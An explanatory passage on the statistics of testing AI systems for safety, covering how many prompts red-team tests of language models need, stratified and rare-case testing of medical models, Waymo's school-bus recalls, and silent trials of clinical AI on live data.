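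Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors count good engineering as evidence of safety without hiding assumptions in the prior, an advantage over both Kalra and Paddock's method and ordinary Bayesian analysis. But it doesn't make extreme safety claims easy to prove, and Strigini (2021) says that proving them may be very hard even after counting all the evidence from before the car starts driving.

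### Safety tests of language models

The same arithmetic applies to red-team evaluations of language models, in which testers send a model prompts designed to elicit harmful output and count how often they succeed. AdvBench, a widely used public set, has 520 prompts. If none of them elicits harmful output, Kaur calculates a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the rate of harmful output for such prompts.

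Whether that is reassuring depends on how rare the harm is:

| True rate of harmful output | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A set of this size is therefore adequate for harms that occur once in 100 prompts but nearly useless for those that occur once in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is too few even for harms that occur once in 1,000 prompts.

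Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Suppose the old model produces harmful output for 1% of prompts and the new one for 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, that chance falls to 22.6%. If both rates were a tenth as high, testers would need about 37,000 prompts per model.

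Kaur also calculates how far a result should change someone's mind, using the same kind of odds as Zhao and colleagues. If someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that, a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%. A single harmful output would raise it to about 61%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate to about 7%. With 520 prompts, Kaur finds that a clean result becomes more informative than a single failure when the higher rate exceeds about 1.3 in 1,000.

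These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain many variants of the same request. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of variants per request and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper bound then rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

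Testers also need to specify what they are counting. Kaur discusses the published safety results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response that counted as harmful. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so they would want to know the rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the published figures.

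Besides sending more prompts, testers can get stronger evidence by oversampling the kinds of request most likely to cause trouble or by using skilled attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Kaur gives an illustrative example of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Lowering the odds that much with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if an unsafe model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and a safe model's is 1 in 2,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

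A failed campaign is evidence that a model is safe only if the method succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If it succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would not help testers tell which kind they had tested. Testers therefore have to measure how often their method works on a model they know is capable of the harm, and estimate how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build models that could be used for the first measurement but almost never report the result.

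## Testing rare and borderline cases separately

A test can be large enough overall and still include very few of the cases that matter most. Suppose evaluators test a model on 1,000 people who have a disease. Of these, 950 have the typical form, and the model catches 98% of them. The other 50 have a rare form, and the model catches 40%. Overall, the model catches 951 of the 1,000, a sensitivity of 95% with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. If it missed every one of the rare cases, its sensitivity would still be 93%.

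The rare form makes up 5% of the cases but 30 of the 49 misses. If it is also the more dangerous form, it accounts for an even larger share of the harm. Fifty cases are also too few to estimate sensitivity in the rare group precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54% (by Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual formula). Evaluators can address both problems by defining the rare form in advance as a stratum, a subgroup scored separately, and deliberately including more cases of it.

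### Hidden stratification

Often nobody has labelled the dangerous subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may do worse.

One study examined a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. When a radiologist reviewed its errors, many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains were visible in 80% of the test set's pneumothorax X-rays. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, probably because the model had learned to recognise the treatment. It therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since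 an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but it caught only 90.0% of subtle fractures. There were only 38 of these, so the true figure could be from about 76% to 96%. Another model, for X-rays of bones and joints, had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap unlikely to affect patients because the disease is rarely an urgent finding.

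More recently, Bellibatlu and colleagues also found large gaps. They evaluated a model on 99,492 records from 130 US hospitals, and its AUC differed by 0.262 between demographic groups, about the difference between a good model and one that barely beats chance. They found the same pattern when they predicted credit risk and income.

### Clear-cut and doubtful cases

A model also looks more accurate when its test cases are clear-cut, which medical researchers call a spectrum effect. The hip-fracture model caught 98.3% of mildly displaced fractures, all of the moderately displaced ones and 99.6% of the severely displaced ones. Its sensitivity would be 99.8% if it were tested only on moderately and severely displaced fractures, but 90% if it were tested only on subtle ones.

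Clear-cut negative cases also raise the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, most encounters ended without admission, which probably helps explain why the second version of Epic's sepsis model did better across all encounters than among patients admitted through the emergency department.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, find spectrum effects in much of the evidence for medical language models. One of their examples is a study by Saenz and colleagues of an autonomous primary care system. When the system's confidence passed a threshold, its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters. Below the threshold, agreement was 87.0%, so disagreements were about three and a half times as common. The study had also selected encounters that dealt with a single problem and ended in a fairly definite diagnosis.

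AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients before their appointments. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. This was a sensible precaution for a first trial in a real clinic, but it means the results can't show how AMIE would handle an emergency.

### Designing a test by strata

Before seeing any results, evaluators list the situations in which an error would do the most harm or seems most likely. They then write a rule that assigns every case to exactly one stratum. The rule should use facts about the case rather than the model's output, because a stratum of "cases that were difficult for the model" changes with every new model.

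The evaluators next need each stratum's share of the cases the system will meet, which they can estimate from a random sample. They collect extra cases from the rare strata, score each stratum, and combine the results using the population shares. If *W*ₕ is the population share of stratum *h* and *p*ₕ the measured sensitivity in it, the stratified estimate is

overall sensitivity = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ

Without the weights, evaluators who tested 500 typical and 500 rare cases from the opening example would underestimate sensitivity at 69%. With the weights, they would get 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40%, or 95.1%, as before.

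With *n*ₕ cases from each stratum, the variance of the estimate is

variance = Σ *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

and the margin of error is 1.96 times its square root. For a fixed total of *n* cases, the variance is smallest when

*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕ*s*ₕ / Σ *W*ₕ*s*ₕ, where *s*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ))

So a stratum should get more cases if it is large or if the model's results in it are mixed. In the example, this optimal allocation takes 156 of the 1,000 cases from the rare group. The rule depends on sensitivities that are unknown before the test, but a rough guess is often good enough. Assuming a sensitivity of 50% for the rare group, the most cautious guess, gives 158 cases.

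This allocation is optimal only for estimating the average. Someone worried about the rare form would choose differently:

| Typical / rare cases tested | Margin of error, overall | Margin of error, rare group |
|---|---|---|
| 950 / 50 (population shares) | 1.1 points | 13.6 points |
| 844 / 156 (optimal for the average) | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 500 / 500 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

An even split makes the overall estimate slightly less precise but cuts the margin of error for the rare group by more than two-thirds, which is usually worthwhile for a safety-critical system.

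Rare cases are hard to find. If only one positive case in 20 has the rare form, a hospital would have to review about 10,000 positive cases to find 500. Searching the archive by diagnosis code is quicker, but it finds only the cases that clinicians recognised, which are probably the easier ones. This creates a spectrum effect within the rare stratum that weighting cannot remove.

Errors in the population shares matter less for safety. If the rare form made up 10% of cases instead of 5%, overall sensitivity would fall from 95% to 92%, but sensitivity for the rare form would still be 40%.

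### A minimum for every stratum

Once each stratum has its own score, evaluators can require a minimum in all of them. Suppose they require evidence at the 95% level that sensitivity is above 90%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model passes in a stratum if it catches 29 cases out of 29. With one miss, it must catch 45 out of 46. But a model whose true sensitivity is 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. To give it an 80% chance of passing, evaluators need about 180 cases in the stratum.

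Small strata often have too few cases to show whether a model meets the required minimum, so Bellibatlu and colleagues allow a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". This helps because people easily mistake "we found no significant problem" for "there is no problem". In the opening example, the 50 rare cases are enough to fail the model against a 90% minimum. But if the model had caught 46 of them (92%), 50 cases would have been too few to pass it.

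Testing many strata raises the risk of a false alarm, a problem known as multiple comparisons. Suppose a model is just good enough in each of 20 strata, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a stratum deficient. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction to reduce this risk. For each stratum, an evaluator calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the model met the minimum in that stratum. The stratum with the smallest p-value is declared deficient only if that value is below 0.05/20, the next only if its value is below 0.05/19, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that is too large and declares no further strata deficient.

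This protects the developer from false alarms, but it also makes it harder to declare a real failure. Where lives are at stake, it may be better to make the developer show that the model meets the minimum in every stratum. That approach needs no correction, because a model that falls below the minimum in any stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, it also makes good models more likely to fail. A model with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent strata would pass all ten only 11% of the time. It is therefore better to use a few strata with many cases in each.

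### Subgroups nobody thought to define

Evaluators can define strata only for dangers they foresee. To find others, a specialist can label the test cases in more detail, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with the hip fractures, or look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how they noticed the chest drains. Both methods take a lot of specialist time, and someone reviewing errors can easily overlook a pattern that shows up in only a few cases.

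They also tried a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases automatically. Among the pneumothorax X-rays, it produced one group with many errors and another with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, a difference a radiologist comparing the two could have spotted quickly. On the bone and joint X-rays, the groups contained nearly the same mix of cases, so the algorithm was little help.

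More fundamentally, clustering can miss failures because it usually works on a neural network's internal representation of each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore variation unrelated to the label. Two images from differently adjusted machines may therefore have similar representations even if the network does worse on one of them. Hospital records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the subgroups in which models fail do not always match the details developers have on file.

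For these reasons, it makes sense to keep part of the test set as a plain random sample, where unforeseen kinds of cases can appear, and to have someone examine every serious error. If evaluators find a subgroup with poor results this way, they should confirm the finding on new cases, since anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find one with a bad score by chance.

### Language models that agree with the guidelines

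A high average can also hide serious errors because it measures something other than safety. Sivanathan and colleagues argue this about clinical language models, citing a study by Agweyu and colleagues of a model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but in 7.8% of encounters it also gave actively harmful advice, most often by suggesting an inappropriate medication or omitting a critical possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed this advice fully or partly in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all encounters.

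If both percentages refer to the same encounters, the model's guidance both agreed with the guidelines and was harmful in at least 6.8% of them. Splitting the agreement score into strata might not have revealed this overlap, and finding it required counting harmful recommendations directly.

Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result, so the harm was less serious than readers might infer from these numbers. In addition, the Kenyan model advised clinicians, whereas Sivanathan and colleagues are mainly concerned with language models that would decide alone how urgently a patient needs care. The clinicians rejected 41% of the harmful advice, a safeguard that an autonomous system would lack.

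On a benchmark built from 4,249 clinical management decisions, models made errors that could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Of all errors, 76.6% were failures to recommend something the patient needed. In another study, an OpenAI reasoning model outscored physicians on diagnosis but did not include significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model may have no advantage on these diagnoses, or the study may have included too few of them to detect a difference.

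### Cases on which experts disagree

To score a stratum, evaluators need to know the right answers, but experts may disagree about borderline cases. Leaving those cases out can overstate how accurate the model will be in use, because its users will still encounter them. If a model is right on 97% of 900 clear cases and 60% of 100 disputed ones, its accuracy is 93.3%, but dropping the disputed cases raises the measured accuracy to 97%.

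One solution is panel adjudication, in which several experts judge each case separately and settle disagreements by vote or discussion. If each of three experts is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Experts who trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice. Even with a panel that is right 90% of the time, a perfect model would score only 90%, because it would be marked wrong whenever the panel was mistaken.

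Evaluators can instead follow patients to see what happens to them. This can settle whether a doubtful spot on a scan was cancer, but it takes time, some patients drop out, and treatment in the meantime may change the outcome. It can also give a different result from judging the advice itself. In the Kenyan study, 7.8% of encounters involved harmful advice when judged by its content, but none did when judged by follow-up. Patients can do well despite bad advice, so following a modest number of them is a weak test of whether the advice was safe.

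Graded labels keep the disagreement instead of resolving it. If three of five experts see a fracture, the label is 0.6. Evaluators can compare the model's probability *q* with each expert's vote and average the squared differences:

average error = 0.6 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.4 × *q*²

The error is smallest, at 0.24, when the model also gives a probability of 0.6, and rises to 0.40 when the model gives a fracture a probability of 1. This scoring favors intermediate probabilities when experts are unsure, whereas scoring against a yes-or-no label would penalize them. But five votes measure doubt only roughly, and experts can all be confident and wrong.

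Follow-up is the best choice when a later test can establish the facts and treatment won't have changed them. A panel is better for judging whether a decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. If the panel is still split after discussion, a graded label reflects its views more accurately than a narrow majority vote.

### When a system should abstain

In some borderline cases the right output is no decision at all, and the system should pass the case to a person. Suppose the model gives a probability *p* that a patient has the disease. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and flagging the patient costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Abstaining is the cheapest option when

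referral cost / miss cost < *p* < 1 − referral cost / false-alarm cost

If a miss is assigned a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a referral 2, the system should abstain and refer the patient whenever the probability of disease is between 2% and 80%. Most of that range lies above the probability at which the model would otherwise raise an alarm, because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that only very low probabilities justify clearing a patient.

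The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, including in the rare strata, which have the fewest cases to check them against. Language models seem to be poorly calibrated when information is missing. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test by Auger and Scott with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. As the patient's history was reduced from complete to 20% complete, the rate at which a model flagged that it had too little information to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. A confidence threshold would not catch a model that stays confident with too little information. A safer design also makes the system abstain in any stratum where it failed to meet the minimum or the result was inconclusive.

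A system could sometimes ask for the missing information instead of handing over the case, but whether this helps depends on how it asks. In one benchmark that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. But in a randomised study of 13,917 people, AI agents that conducted a systematic symptom interview before committing to a diagnosis did better than agents that let the user lead.

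Abstention makes scores harder to compare, because a system can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest cases. Evaluators should report the share of cases the system answers, its errors on those cases, and what happens to the rest. In the study by Saenz and colleagues, the confidence threshold screened out 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one. This helps if a clinician then sees those patients. But the threshold also sends clinicians many cases that the system had got right, and too many referrals can crowd emergency departments.

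### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless cars show that a system with a good overall record can still fail in a rare situation. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But in autumn 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children with their red lights flashing or stop arms extended, which is illegal in Texas.

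Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software wrongly classified some cars that were stopping for a school bus as being in its way, and those cars drove on. Because an update can break behaviour in situations that have little to do with its purpose, developers have to retest a stratum of stopped school buses with every release.

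None of these incidents caused a collision, so they did not affect Waymo's crash rate and were found in other ways. Waymo's monitoring picked up one event on 22 September, and its engineers traced the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The reports were about a car in Atlanta. That case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported anything.

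By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Austin ISD complained in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of them came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo was installing the update car by car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. That can't explain the violations in the new year. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, and that the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

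One of the later violations shows that abstaining doesn't prevent an error if the person who takes over gets the answer wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the software alone would have counted this as a success, because the car had stopped.

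Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's cars should be compared with human drivers rather than with perfect driving. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that put illegal passing of school buses at about 39.3 million violations. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but checking it requires the number of buses each group encountered as well as the number of violations. Education Week (2026) quotes Peña as saying that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If those include enough stopped buses, and someone checks every encounter, Waymo could measure its violation rate accurately within weeks. About 3,000 encounters without a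 violation would put the upper bound on that rate at one in 1,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the missing count of how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update was complete. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The incidents show that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before. For example, if there had been 40 incidents in the three months before the update and 60 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had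 halved. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars were validated for until it had fixed the problem. The cars would then avoid areas where buses were picking up children, and shut down safely if they met a stopped bus anyway. The Austin school district had made a similar request, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Both proposals would make the system abstain from a whole category of cases, and under the district's, Waymo would lose several hours of business a day.

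Waymo did accept such a restriction on freeways a year later. Its cars entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November 2026, without a collision. This came after a July recall over cars driving into freeway construction zones, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, Rivers reports. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers the resulting recall and a second one, for cars that did not properly follow people directing traffic by hand. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the second problem.

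## Silent trials on live cases

A model can do well on past cases, even in every stratum, and still fail on data as they arrive. A silent trial, which hides the model's output from the people making the decisions, can reveal such failures before anyone relies on the model. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for the method, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation".

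In a silent trial, nobody acts on the predictions, so they can't change the outcomes used to check them. But the trial doesn't reveal outcomes that were already missing. A court that ran a risk score silently would still not learn how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

### The procedure

Evaluators first lock the model, so every prediction comes from the same version with the same alert threshold. They then connect it to the data it would use in service. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes this setup at Amsterdam UMC. Every morning, the system automatically scores all cardiology outpatients with an appointment that day for their risk of an unplanned hospital stay or death within two years.

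The system logs each prediction with its time and, ideally, the inputs exactly as they arrived. Evaluators can use the times to check whether a warning would have come early enough to be useful. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends recording when a patient's score first crosses the threshold and comparing that with when clinicians recognised the problem. This comparison is fair in a silent trial because the alert cannot have prompted the clinicians.

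Hiding the output usually requires separating the people who run the model from those who treat the patients. Approval is often less demanding than for a trial that affects care. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies in the US typically qualify for expedited ethics review, although the review board must also decide whether the system counts as a medical device.

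Once the outcomes are known, evaluators compare the results with limits they set beforehand. The limits in this table are illustrative:

| What evaluators check | When they can tell | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Within days | A required input is missing for more than 2% of patients |
| Number of alerts | Within weeks | More than 20 a day, the most that staff can check |
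| Sensitivity | Once outcomes are known | The whole 95% interval is below 80% |
| Sensitivity in each stratum | Last, because small strata fill slowly | The whole 95% interval is below 70% |

The model passes on sensitivity if the whole interval is above the limit. If the interval includes the limit, the trial continues to its planned end, and the verdict may be "inconclusive". Evaluators should decide in advance when the trial will end, because if they check every month and stop at the first good result, that result may be due to chance.

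Some failures require only a pause. If a software fault causes an input to go missing, engineers can repair the fault, lock the system again and restart the count with new cases. The project should end if there is no practical repair, for example because a crucial input never arrives in time, or because any threshold that catches enough cases produces more alerts than staff can handle.

### A model that flagged every kidney

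*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random test set but 0.50 in a silent trial from August to December 2020, when it flagged all 523 kidneys.

The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and more often had an obstruction on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The model performed poorly because the training images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

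By then they had used these cases to find the fault, so the 0.85 was no longer an independent result. They retrained the model on the old and new cases together and ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys. The AUC was 0.91, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. The clinicians had agreed beforehand to aim for 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful.

### Tracing a loss of accuracy to its source

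A drop in performance is usually smaller than this and harder to explain. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate two possible causes. Their model scores adult inpatients at the University of Michigan daily on their risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that infects the gut. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017.

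The training data came from a research database that receives records between a day and a week late, after several rounds of processing. This is too slow for daily predictions, so the researchers built a live feed with a delay of less than eight hours. The model ran on this feed from July 2020 to June 2021, and no clinician saw the scores.

The live data and the 2019–20 test data came from different years and different sources, so comparing the results would not separate the effects of the two changes. After the live year ended, the researchers therefore extracted the same patients' records from the research database and scored them again with the same model. They measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower scores are better.

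| Year | Source of data | Stays | Infections | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 25,341 | 157 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 26,864 | 188 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 26,864 | 188 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in how the data reached the model. The total loss is therefore the sum of two parts:

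loss of AUC = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

rise in Brier score = (0.186 − 0.163) + (0.189 − 0.186) = 0.023 + 0.003 = 0.026

(The published rise is 0.025 because the researchers calculated it before rounding.) The change of year slightly improved the AUC, so the live feed accounts for the whole loss. But nearly nine-tenths of the rise in the Brier score came from the change of year. The claim in the paper's abstract that the gap was mainly due to the data feed is therefore true only of the AUC.

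Even the loss of AUC could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The researchers estimated their intervals by resampling each dataset separately. The last two rows cover the same patients, so using the same resampled patients for both would probably have given a more precise estimate.

Ötles and colleagues call the model's calibration fair, but its scores were much too high to use as probabilities. Only 0.7% of stays in the live year involved an infection, so a forecast of 0.7% for everyone would have had a Brier score of about 0.007, far lower than the model's. Because infections were so rare, the rise in the Brier score from the year before must come mostly from higher scores for uninfected patients. With a fixed alert threshold, higher scores for these patients lead to more false alerts. The share of flagged patients who had an infection fell from 3.6% to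 2.6%, so staff would have had to handle about 38 flags per infection instead of 28.

The researchers also compared the model's 8,070 inputs across the two sources and found that 77% differed at least once, though only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences mattered, they replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the research database's version. In the first half of the live year, replacing the records of earlier medication raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787, while most other replacements made almost no difference.

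Some of the differences were programming faults. For example, the two systems processed patient location codes differently, which shared software would fix. Others arose because hospital records keep changing. Doctors often cancel or alter a medication order after entering it, so the research database contains a later version than the live feed did. The researchers replaced orders with records of the drugs staff had given, because those records change less. The live feed also failed completely on 10 of the 356 days.

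The model that goes live may differ from the one that did well on past data. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* reports an AUC of 0.925 for a model with 58 inputs that predicts death in hospital after surgery. The version the hospital ran on live data had 32 inputs and an AUC of 0.874.

### How long to run

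Silent trials have no formal guidelines, so evaluators have to base the length on what they want to learn. Serious faults in the data feed can show up almost at once. On past data, the kidney model had wrongly flagged 31% of unobstructed kidneys. At that rate, the chance of it flagging ten in a row would have been about 1 in 120,000, so ten such cases were enough to show that something was wrong.

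Measuring sensitivity takes much longer, because only positive cases count towards it. If a model catches 80% of infections, Michigan's 188 infections in a year give a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. Three months, with a quarter as many infections, would give a margin of 11.4 points. A short run can also fall in an unusual period. The Michigan model's AUC differed significantly from the previous year's only in March and May when compared month by month.

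The outcome can also take time to occur. The Amsterdam model predicts events over two years, so evaluators can't fully score a prediction until two years after it is made. Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the target outcome. This shortens the trial, but the reliability of the result then depends on how strong the correlation is. If the model does help, patients also go without it while evaluators wait.

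### Newer silent trials

Recent silent trials have also found lower performance on live cases. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicts whether a child will stay for more than three days. The model was right for 88% of patients in the test set, but only 78% of 1,052 live admissions over six months in 2024.

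The error rate nearly doubled between the test set and the silent trial, although Rigny and colleagues describe the results as consistent. A different mix of short and long stays can't explain this, because the model did worse on both. It identified 70% of short stays, down from 79%, and 82% of long ones, down from 91%. Timing may be part of the reason. In the past data, the researchers assumed that diagnosis codes were available on the first day, and the model used everything recorded that day. In the silent trial it made its prediction on admission, when some of this information may not have been recorded yet. An accuracy of 78% could still be good enough for planning beds, but that is easier to judge against a minimum set beforehand.

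Systems based on language models can have the same problem. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number between 0 and 1. For current side effects, the score was 0.92 on past notes and between 0.72 and 0.79 on 884 notes from a three-month silent trial in 2025. The researchers did not calculate the two figures in exactly the same way, but they also conclude that performance fell. They suggest it fell because the live notes used different templates and covered a wider range of symptoms.

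A model's performance can stay stable on live data even when the clinical context changes, as it did in a 2023 study by Schinkel and colleagues cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026).

Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers carry out silent trials of medical AI. They found 75 trials in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology. El Arab and colleagues note that the review found large differences in terminology and reporting. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says that some trials focused on measures that weren't clinically useful, while others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. If a vendor says its tool passed a silent trial, a hospital therefore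 needs to ask what the trial measured and who set the criteria for passing. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, leads a project to write guidance and would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

### Testing again at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and regularly afterwards. In their view, external validation has become the default final test before deployment because studies of real use are rare. Yet researchers often choose the outside data because they are available, not because they resemble data from the places where the model will run.

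Their strongest argument is about models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as the patient's biology. They would want to know how a model that predicts readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ. They propose testing the model on the hospital's past data, then running it silently and adjusting it with the data from that run.

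The main objection is that small hospitals lack the cases and staff for a silent trial. A hospital with a tenth of Michigan's patients would see about 19 *C. difficile* infections a year, so an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of 18 percentage points. It would take ten years to collect as many infections as Michigan did in one, and by then both the model and the hospital would have changed. Staff are also needed to check the results. Gallifant and colleagues paid about $18.50 to run their system on the 884 notes, but each note had 36 labels to compare with a human reviewer's, for a total of 31,824. El Arab and colleagues report that hospitals vary widely in how they evaluate and monitor AI, and that staffing, contracts and incompatible systems make this harder for some of them.

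The objection applies mainly to measuring accuracy. Hospitals don't need outcomes to compare live inputs with the later records, as Ötles and colleagues did, or to count alerts. A small hospital could do both within weeks, and could estimate accuracy by pooling its outcomes with those of similar hospitals. Local testing would then add to external validation instead of replacing it.

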